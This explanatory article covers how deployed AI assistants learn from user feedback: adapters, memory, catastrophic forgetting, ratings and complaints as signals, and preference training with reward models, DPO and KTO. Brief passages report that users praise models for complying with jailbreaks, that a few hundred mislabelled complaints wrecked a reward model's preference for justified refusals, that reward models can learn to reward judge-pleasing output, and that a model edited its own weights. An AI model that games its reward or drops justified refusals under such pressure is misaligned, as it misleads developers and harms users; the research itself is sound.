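# Continuous Learning from User Feedback in Deployed AI Assistants: Preference Learning, Critique, Privacy Controls and Freezing

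## What can change in an assistant after release

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model behind an interface where people type requests. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People react to an assistant's answers by clicking a thumbs-up, rewriting a draft or complaining that something is wrong. Continuous learning from user feedback turns those reactions into lasting changes in how the assistant behaves. A developer can train the model again, or a product can save what a user said as text and include it in the model's input later.

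Adaptation is any lasting change in an assistant's behaviour after release that results from its use. A freeze is a decision by the developer or the operator (the company that builds a product on the developer's model) to stop some or all adaptation, temporarily or permanently. Who should be able to turn adaptation on or off, and what they should know first, depends a good deal on which part of the system changes. For example, a saved sentence affects different people than a retrained model does, and it is easier to undo.

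### Weights, context and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns input text into output. During training, the model repeatedly makes predictions, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The first and longest round of training, on general text, is pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, which the developer can release, or restore if a later version turns out worse.

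Context is the text the model reads when producing an answer. It includes the conversation so far, attached files, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the operator places before every conversation. Context affects the answer without changing the model's weights. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could take in about two million tokens (words or pieces of words). *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, equates this to about 25 novels.

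Fine-tuning all the weights separately for every customer would cost too much, so developers often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the model. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ (of size $d \times r$) and $A$ (of size $r \times k$), so that the model computes with

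$$W' = W + BA.$$

The number $r$ is small, often 8 or 16. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at $r = 8$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing $BA$ restores the original model. The small size also limits how much an adapter can change. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but cannot turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

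### What a rating does at the time

Most assistants do not learn from a conversation as it happens, at least not in their weights, though many people believe they do. Transformer explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

The belief is understandable because two other mechanisms look like learning. A correction typed into a chat becomes part of the context, so the next answer improves. Many products also keep a memory, which is text about a user or task that the software stores and shows to the model in later conversations, so the assistant seems to have learned from earlier ones. The thumbs-up itself goes into a database. It may enter a training run weeks or months later, if the developer selects it and the user has not opted out, and any effect appears in the checkpoint that run produces.

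The delay makes sense. Transformer notes that if every reaction changed the model immediately, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training eventually.

### One correction in four places

Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe, gets cups and degrees Fahrenheit, and types "use metric units". The next reply uses grams and Celsius because the correction is in the conversation's context. This isn't yet adaptation, since the assistant goes back to cups in a new conversation. For the correction to last, it has to be stored in one of four places.

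The assistant's software might write a line into a user's memory, such as "prefers metric units". From the next conversation on, the assistant gives weights in grams, but only to that user. The user can read the line (if the product shows it) and delete it. The assistant may also apply the preference where it isn't wanted, such as when the user is helping a child with an exercise on inches.

Suppose a design office's assistant has its own adapter, and staff correct the assistant's units to metric forty times in a month. The next training run turns those corrections into examples and updates the adapter. The assistant then uses metric by default for everyone in the office, including the colleague who writes to suppliers in Ohio. The adapter has no readable line about units, so the only way to check for the change is to ask the assistant for some measurements and see which units it uses.

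A simpler option for the operator of a cooking app is to read the complaints and add a sentence to the system prompt. All the app's users then get measurements in grams, whether or not they complained. With this approach, a person reads the feedback and decides what it means, a step often missing from training.

Finally, the developer can pool the correction with a very large number of other reactions and train the shared weights on them. A single correction barely changes the weights. If many users make the same correction, the next checkpoint may answer in metric for everybody. It may also learn a narrower rule, such as using metric for people who write in French, or a much broader one, such as abandoning a default whenever a user objects. The corrections are consistent with all of these rules, so the developer has to test the model to find out which one it learned.

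| Where the change sits | Who is affected | How fast it takes hold | Can anyone inspect it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Everyone who uses that checkpoint | At the release after the next training run | Only indirectly, by testing behaviour | Yes, by restoring an older checkpoint, at the price of every other improvement since |
| Adapter | One user, team or organisation | After a training run for that adapter | Only indirectly, by testing behaviour | Yes, by removing the adapter or restoring an older one; a single lesson is hard to take out |
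| Stored memory | Usually one user, sometimes a shared workspace | From the next conversation, sometimes sooner | Yes, as text, if the product displays it | Yes, by editing or deleting the entry |
| System prompt | All users of the operator's product | As soon as the operator changes the text | Yes for the operator, often not for users | Yes, by putting the old text back |

The case for changing weights, despite the drawbacks shown in the table, is that text has to be found and reread every time. The founders of Engram, a startup that trains customers' knowledge into models, make this argument in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview. Dan Biderman says that the hard part of retrieval is knowing what to look for, and Jessy Lin adds that a model that only looks things up won't make connections nobody asked it to search for. Both have a commercial interest in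 this argument, but Biderman also concedes that the main weakness of weights is that many facts keep changing and are awkward to imprint. The venture capital firm a16z's *why we need continual learning*, which also argues for learning in the weights, starts by acknowledging that learning from context works.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The weights that users share also store all of the model's skills, with no separate set for French or arithmetic. When training reduces the error on new examples, it also changes weights that older skills depend on, and the new examples don't measure the damage. The resulting loss of old skills is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer cites some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

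IBM, in an article on new memory designs, sorts the remedies into three families. With replay, the developer mixes old data, or imitations of it, into the new. Dynamic architectures add fresh capacity for each new skill. Regularization makes important weights expensive to move, and its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It trains on the new task with an added penalty:

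$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value after the old training, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old task depends on it. A weight with a small $F_i$ can change freely. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily changes to the weights are penalized. No value of $\lambda$ removes the problem entirely, because the model learns little if it is too high and forgets the old task if it is too low.

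Continual learning can work well in practice. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept entering production while the old ones stayed in use, and the machines generated too much data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the baselines, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The result is encouraging, but a chatbot is a much harder case because, unlike with Bosch's 25 configurations, there is no list of what a general assistant must not forget.

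*Scaling Compute on Context*, a conference talk by Engram researcher Morris (2026), describes the problems with training a language model directly on a private collection of text, such as companies' annual financial reports. The training error can fall to almost nothing, but the model's output collapses when it has to write something. It can answer a question only if the collection already contains both the question and its answer. Morris prefers to generate a lot of synthetic text from the collection and continue pretraining on that. But this overwrites some of the original pretraining, and the developer must then repeat the later training that taught the model to behave as an assistant.

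Constant updating is hard because any update to the shared weights can break something nobody was trying to change, and faster chips won't remove that risk. A training run meant to teach metric units could in principle weaken the model's Portuguese or its refusals of dangerous requests, so the developer would have to test for both. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, similarly sees fixed weights as a source of trust, because what worked yesterday should work today.

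### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning means adding knowledge bit by bit while keeping the old, which people do and these models mostly can't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Some researchers expected a solution in 2026, including his colleague Sholto Douglas, who predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued that it would take longer than the next few years. Transformer, which collected these forecasts, reports that the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about how serious this limitation was.

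Others doubted that the problem needed solving. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes what he takes to be the large laboratories' bet. If a model is trained on millions of checkable tasks and given a long enough context window, six months of experience in a job might fit into that window, with no change to the weights. Patel himself thinks the laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data, which is what happens when people use the models.

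Companies selling "continual learning" have mostly sold more frequent retraining. According to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, Trajectory, whose customers include the legal AI company Harvey, updates its models once a week and leaves them unchanged in between. It aims to update them daily. Datawizz (2026), announcing a product called Continuous Learning, described a pipeline that turns users' edits and reopened support tickets into training data, then tests each update before rollout. The company says that "continuous" is configurable and not always on. Some developers update their models every few hours, but still through separate training runs.

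Engram makes the boldest claims. It came out of stealth in June 2026 with $98 million in funding and named Microsoft, Notion and Harvey as early partners (Engram, 2026). Its website describes its models as "always training". In their interview with Sequoia Capital, the founders say they train one model per team, mostly with adapters, on the team's documents and its conversations with AI agents. This requires access to the weights, so open models are the easiest to work with. Biderman says a model trained this way can need 100 times fewer tokens because it no longer has to reread the same files, but he offers no test results for the company's claims in the interview. He calls the question of what belongs in the weights and what belongs in an external store "an unsolved problem".

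Morris says that when Engram started, its gains levelled off however much data the team generated or however long it trained, because a model can learn only so much from a fixed collection in one go. He says more sophisticated methods can make the training gradually harder and keep the improvement going, but he showed no experiments in the talk and describes the whole approach as very early.

Research prototypes come closer to learning during use. Google's Titans design runs a small memory module next to the main model. The module updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Google later built on this idea with Hope, a prototype whose parts change at different speeds. Hope beat a standard model on language and common-sense benchmarks, and IBM reports that it also did well at finding details in long texts. Neither kind of test is strong evidence of how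 a model would handle months of corrections from real users, and Goodhart judged that the results do not resolve forgetting. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* presents a related method in which the model compresses its context into weights as it processes the text. The investor Tunguz points out that, with designs like this, one checkpoint that serves millions of people turns into millions of slightly different models. A developer who now tests one model before release would have to decide what testing means for the rest.

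*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint posted in November by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, describes an open model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly, without training or user feedback. The model was given its own weights, graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for trying out edits. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), it submitted three edits and withdrew five in the main set of eight sessions. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, while one of the other two made no significant difference. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would need to in continual learning. The newspaper found no independent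 replication, and Fan, Liu and their co-authors want a person to approve every model that has changed itself.

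## What user reactions reveal and what they hide

Before an assistant can learn from a user's reaction, the developer has to decide what the reaction meant. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is what the developer infers from behaviour, such as an accepted edit or a complaint in the next message. Most users rarely give explicit feedback, so researchers have turned to conversation logs, which contain far more feedback but are harder to interpret.

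### Ratings and side-by-side choices

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers who used Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside Google. The programmers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings show whether the user liked the answer when they read it, but not why, or whether the code later worked.

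The small number of ratings matters more because they don't come from a random sample of users. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, the most common reason for not leaving feedback was not knowing about the option (34.6%), and another 26.9% lacked the time or interest. Ratings therefore over-represent people who know about the option and care enough to use it. This is selection bias, and collecting more ratings from the same sort of people doesn't remove it. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that ratings of a customer chat service leaned positive, partly because many customers left none.

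People's ratings can also disagree with what they say. According to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018), users rated fewer than half of their conversations with the bots in Amazon's Alexa Prize contest, and the scores did not correlate with what they had told the bots. Emoji have an even narrower meaning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's Love Reactions mainly capture positive tone.

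Some people rate generously and others harshly. A side-by-side choice avoids this problem because the same person judges both answers, but the developer gets such choices only when the product shows two answers and asks. A choice shows which answer the user preferred, though both may be wrong. Long answers are also hard to compare. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tried a small human comparison and found that the length of the answers obscured details and that the topics required broad expertise. An ordinary user in a hurry will probably go by tone and layout.

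### Edits, repeated requests and return visits

Programmers have to work with the code they keep, so their edits should be more informative than a click. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used edits to train a code-completion model at Tencent, where more than 10,000 daily users each triggered an average of 273 completion requests a day. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the code before and after the cursor. Once the user moves on, it treats the code now between those two parts as the correct answer. A second model trims that code to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove unsafe or inconsistent examples.

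Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, the acceptance rate was 37.55%, against 25.01% for the model without this training. At Tencent, the share of all code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Part of the training taught the model when to suggest nothing, so some of the higher acceptance may come from making fewer bad suggestions. Dong and colleagues concede that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick hack. A reverted edit is also ambiguous, since the programmer may have changed the plan, and in a chat there is often nothing to accept or revert.

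Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 4.77% of messages, the user repeated a request without adding anything. This often means the first answer failed, but the user may just want another result, such as a second slogan.

Developers can record return visits for every user who has an account, not just those who choose to rate answers. But the signal arrives late and doesn't identify the answer that drove somebody away. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of users' messages over four weeks with whether they came back in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in whether users returned. People also return to a bad tool because their employer provides it, or leave a good one when a project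 ends.

### Complaints in the next message

Users complain in words much more often than they praise. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. In Cider Chat, about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. It makes sense that messages lean negative even where ratings lean positive, since a complaint may get the user a better answer and thanks will not.

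The counts depend heavily on the definition of feedback. Jin and colleagues classed 26.51% of all WildChat messages as new attempts with feedback, including cases where the user only added a detail. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which deals with steering a model towards individual users' preferences, sets out the assumption behind reading such messages as feedback:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(Y_t) - R(Y_{t-1}) \mid \text{the message contains feedback}] > 0$$

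Here $Y_{t-1}$ is the answer before the user's message, $Y_t$ is the answer after it, and $R$ is the user's satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly. In words, people who comment on an answer are, on average, trying to get one they will like better. This may not hold in individual conversations, because the user may be moving on to the next step or have changed their goal, or the model may misunderstand the comment.

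Complaints can also be wrong. A user may object to a correct answer they don't understand, or to a justified refusal. Software that classifies reactions adds errors too. The sentiment classifier Nam and colleagues used often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they separated out the text the programmer had written. After that, its labels matched human judgement on 75% of a checked sample.

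### How much a thank-you is worth

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 700 of them succeed. Users say thanks after 40% of the successes and, out of politeness, after 15% of the failures. The developer then has 280 thanked successes and 45 thanked failures, so 280 of the 325 thanked answers, or 86%, succeeded. In general, if $p$ is the share of answers that succeed, $a$ the rate of thanks after success and $b$ the rate after failure, then

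$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{thanks}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Training only on thanked answers raises the share of successful examples from 70% to 86%, but about one example in seven still trains the model to repeat a failure.

Now suppose the users can't see the outcome. They ask the assistant to cancel a subscription, read that it has done so, and say thanks 30% of the time whether or not it has. The developer gets 210 thanked successes and 90 thanked failures. The success rate among thanked conversations is therefore 70%, the same as the base rate, so the thanks carry no information about success. More conversations wouldn't help, because $a$ and $b$ are equal. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found something similar in simulated customer service, where 80% of the examples a small model learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for.

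Thanks can also mislead a developer who compares two versions of an assistant. If users thank a friendlier version after 30% of its failures instead of 15%, with everything else as in the first case, the number of thanks rises from 325 to 370 while the number of good answers stays at 700.

Users' immediate reactions are least reliable as a sign that a response worked when the result comes later. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, some users accepted AI-written messages word for word with replies such as "perfect". In a separate group of about 50 cases, users sent such messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, often immediately. These cases were very rare, and it's not possible to tell from the study how many of the "perfect" messages went badly. But a developer who counted "perfect" as success would learn of a bad result only if the user came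 back to complain.

### Liu, Zhang and Choi's test of feedback from logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether implicit feedback in logs could improve a model. They used WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS, collected from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Because of this setup, LMSYS contains more edge cases and badly defined tasks.

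They first labelled 109 conversations by hand, marking whether each user message contained praise, a rephrased request, a complaint, a complaint with a correction, a request for missing information, or no feedback. In WildChat they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, a far higher share than Peng and colleagues got from their classifier. For larger samples they relied on GPT-4o-mini, which did much worse than the human labellers. It found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. Some of the noise in the later training data therefore came from the detector rather than the users.

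Praise was a risky signal because users tended to praise the model when it went along with an improper request. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and many of those in LMSYS were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety rules. In WildChat, users also praised good answers to specific and difficult requests.

The researchers therefore focused on complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticized answers in two ways, either from the original request alone or with the old answer and the complaint included. The researchers then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per method. They compared these methods with KTO, which trains a model towards praised answers and away from criticized ones, and with fine-tuning on new answers to random requests. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short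 two-part questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. The scores below are for training on WildChat, and higher is better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticized answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
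| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, without user feedback. Using users' complaints raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. Training on LMSYS gave the same pattern, except that the complaints made no real difference to Mistral's MT-Bench score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

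Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that feedback is a poor signal. They asked models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 real cases, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge that compared the two revisions often failed to recognise the fix. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. In further tests, the judge tended to favour changes in style.

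This is a good reason to distrust the earlier study's comparison of rewritten answers, which used a reward model (a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer). It does less to explain the WildBench losses, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models on the feedback. Their figures for real cases also depend on a model's judgment of whether a revision addressed the complaint, and humans agreed only weakly with that judgment. Both studies may be right, since a complaint can help fix the answer it refers to and still be a poor lesson for other requests. In the real data, a model judged only 47.9% of the feedback to be relevant to everyone who asked the same question. For example, one user's request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe doesn't show that other users want the recipe to be vegan.

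### Newer ways to extract feedback

Researchers settle many of these questions in advance through the instructions they give the model that extracts feedback. In coding conversations, *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) counts thanks as positive only if it clearly refers to the usefulness of the previous answer. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) turns comments into rules for better answers, so a satisfied user who suggests nothing may produce no rule. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on the follow-up messages themselves. If a user asks for an email to a teammate and then for 27 times 4, the second message correctly produces a learning signal close to zero because it is unrelated to the email.

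WildReward is a reward model built entirely from logs. Peng and colleagues had a model sort WildChat follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction and put doubtful cases in the neutral middle. They moved about 12,000 neutral cases to the positive side because the user had praised an answer on a similar subject within two turns. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 examples with a label $y$ from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The reward model estimates the chance that the label exceeds each level, and adds up the results:

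$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

The score is the model's expected rating on a scale from 1 to 4. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, the larger version chose the right answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. On the more general RewardBench, it got 86.0%, well below the best rival's 95.1%. For the same amount of data, using examples from ten times as many users gave better results.

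Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when WildReward scored new answers during training, but only to 58.6 when it scored answers collected beforehand.

The most worrying result concerns 572 examples, about 0.3% of the data, in which users had complained about a justified refusal. Leaving those labels uncorrected reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal from 90.4% to 28.5%, but raised its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 72.0% to 97.0%. A few hundred labels shifted the balance between refusing too little and refusing too much, and a developer who checked only for helpfulness would have seen an improvement.

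Jin and colleagues also rewrite answers using the user's comments, but they discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. They found this filtering essential, and they report gains in following instructions and in suiting individual users. In a separate test on reasoning, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users in that test could point to the faulty step in a solution because human annotators had already marked it, but someone who needs help with a maths problem often can't.

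## Training on user preferences

Preference learning trains a model to produce the answers that people rate higher or choose over others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out the basic steps with a model that summarized Reddit posts. People chose the better of two summaries. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices, then trained the summarizer to score well with the reward model. They could repeat the cycle with new summaries. The method suits hired annotators, who can compare as many pairs as the developer needs. Users normally see one answer at a time, so developers have to adapt the method somewhat to learn from thumbs or emoji ratings.

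### Turning choices into scores

A reward model gives each answer a single number. To train it on choices, the developer needs a rule that links the numbers to the choices, and usually takes one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

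Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should pick $A$. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model so that this rule gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose $A$ and 1.31 when they chose $B$. In the second case, training lowers $A$'s score and raises $B$'s.

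Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so the zero point is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt. A poem with a score of 2 isn't necessarily better than tax advice with a score of 1. The rule also assumes that one set of scores fits everybody, which is reasonable for spelling mistakes but not for jokes.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

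The developer now trains the assistant itself. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under a reference model, usually the checkpoint where training started. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

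where both averages run over answers from the model in training. The reward $r$ pulls the model towards high-scoring answers. The rest is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler), a cost that grows as the updated model's outputs move away from those of the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the assistant may end up giving one high-scoring answer over and over.

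The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answers $A$ and $B$ equally often, and they score 2 and 1. With $\beta = 10$, the best trade-off is to give $A$ 52% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it is 73%, which is also the share of people who prefer $A$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model should give $A$ more than 99.99% of the time, even though only 73% of people prefer it.

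To reach that optimum, the developer uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each step can move the model and needs an extra network to estimate what score to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same prompt instead. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses the common form, in which answer $i$ gets the advantage

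$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first one less likely. If all four earn the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

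### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is slow and often unstable, because the model has to keep writing new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without it, and without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the penalized objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

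The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an amount that grows with the answer's score. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

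The Bradley–Terry formula only needs the difference between two answers to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Write $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the score that the model in training implies for answer $y$. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big).$$

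This loss is the same as the reward model's, except that the scores come from the assistant's own probabilities. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and at least as good at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

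DPO usually learns from a fixed set of response pairs, often written by an earlier model. Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, which is produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. The difference matters for a deployed assistant because its logs are always a little old. By the time the developer trains on them, the model may have stopped making the mistakes users complained about and started making new ones.

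### KTO and the thumbs-down without a partner

DPO also needs two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-down in a chat rates only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

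KTO takes $r = \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely the updated model makes an answer, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Training then maximizes the value

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer has a good label}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it has a bad label.}\end{cases}$$

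In practice, $z_0$ comes from pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. If training makes cheerful wording more likely everywhere, $r$ and $z_0$ rise together and the value hardly changes. To increase the value meaningfully, training has to make the good answer more likely specifically for its own prompt.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. Cider Chat has about seven negative messages for every positive one, so each positive message would get 7 to 10.5 times the weight of a negative one.

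KTO did better than its weaker labels would suggest. After training on the same preference data, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO, though the two methods were nearly level on a test of general knowledge. KTO still reached 50.0% in maths when the data had only one answer per prompt, and so no pairs. In another experiment, KTO outperformed DPO even with up to 90% of the good examples removed.

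KTO is also robust to some mislabelled clicks. The curve $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, so an example that strongly contradicts what the model has learned barely changes the weights. This helps if somebody clicked the wrong thumb button, but the model may also learn little from examples that are correctly labelled but difficult.

The researchers used converted preference data and discarded examples at random, so these experiments don't test the effect of selection bias in real ratings, which no choice of $\lambda$ can correct. When Liu and colleagues used KTO to train Vicuna on actual praise and complaints, the model hardly improved. KTO removes the need for paired responses, but thumbs ratings may still contain too little information for a model to learn much from.

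### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the training of reasoning models now uses no human preferences. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the dominant approach for reasoning after pretraining. In this method, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. Developers still need preferences for qualities that no program can check this way, such as tact or the quality of a holiday plan.

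DPO and KTO remain in use, often alongside newer methods. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a model to score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. It uses the scores either to pick the best and worst answers as a pair for DPO or directly as the reward for GRPO. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train a model that writes rubrics, which then guide the training of a report-writing model.

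Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current training method in unusual detail. Every two weeks, annotators compare answers from the latest checkpoints with those of other models on 200–300 prompts, and rate each answer on nine attributes, such as correctness, focus and tone. Five people label each pair, and the company averages the labels of the three who agree most. It uses these labels to calibrate a language model that acts as the reward model. During GRPO, the reward model compares each new answer with a fixed answer from another model and returns one of five verdicts. Scoring answers separately worked less well because the scores bunched together in about a quarter of the range, which left GRPO with little difference to learn from.

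The fresh labels were necessary because people's priorities changed as the model improved. Annotators cared most about coverage of the question when judging early, weak checkpoints, and more about focus later. A reward model trained only on the early labels would have kept rewarding longer answers after annotators began to want less padding. Reflection AI also regards new labels on the trained model's own answers as the only reliable way to detect when the model has learned to produce what the judge scores highly rather than what people prefer.

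All of these labels come from annotators rather than Beam's users. A company with a popular chatbot has far more user reactions, and Meta has published results from training on them.

### Meta's experiment with Love Reactions

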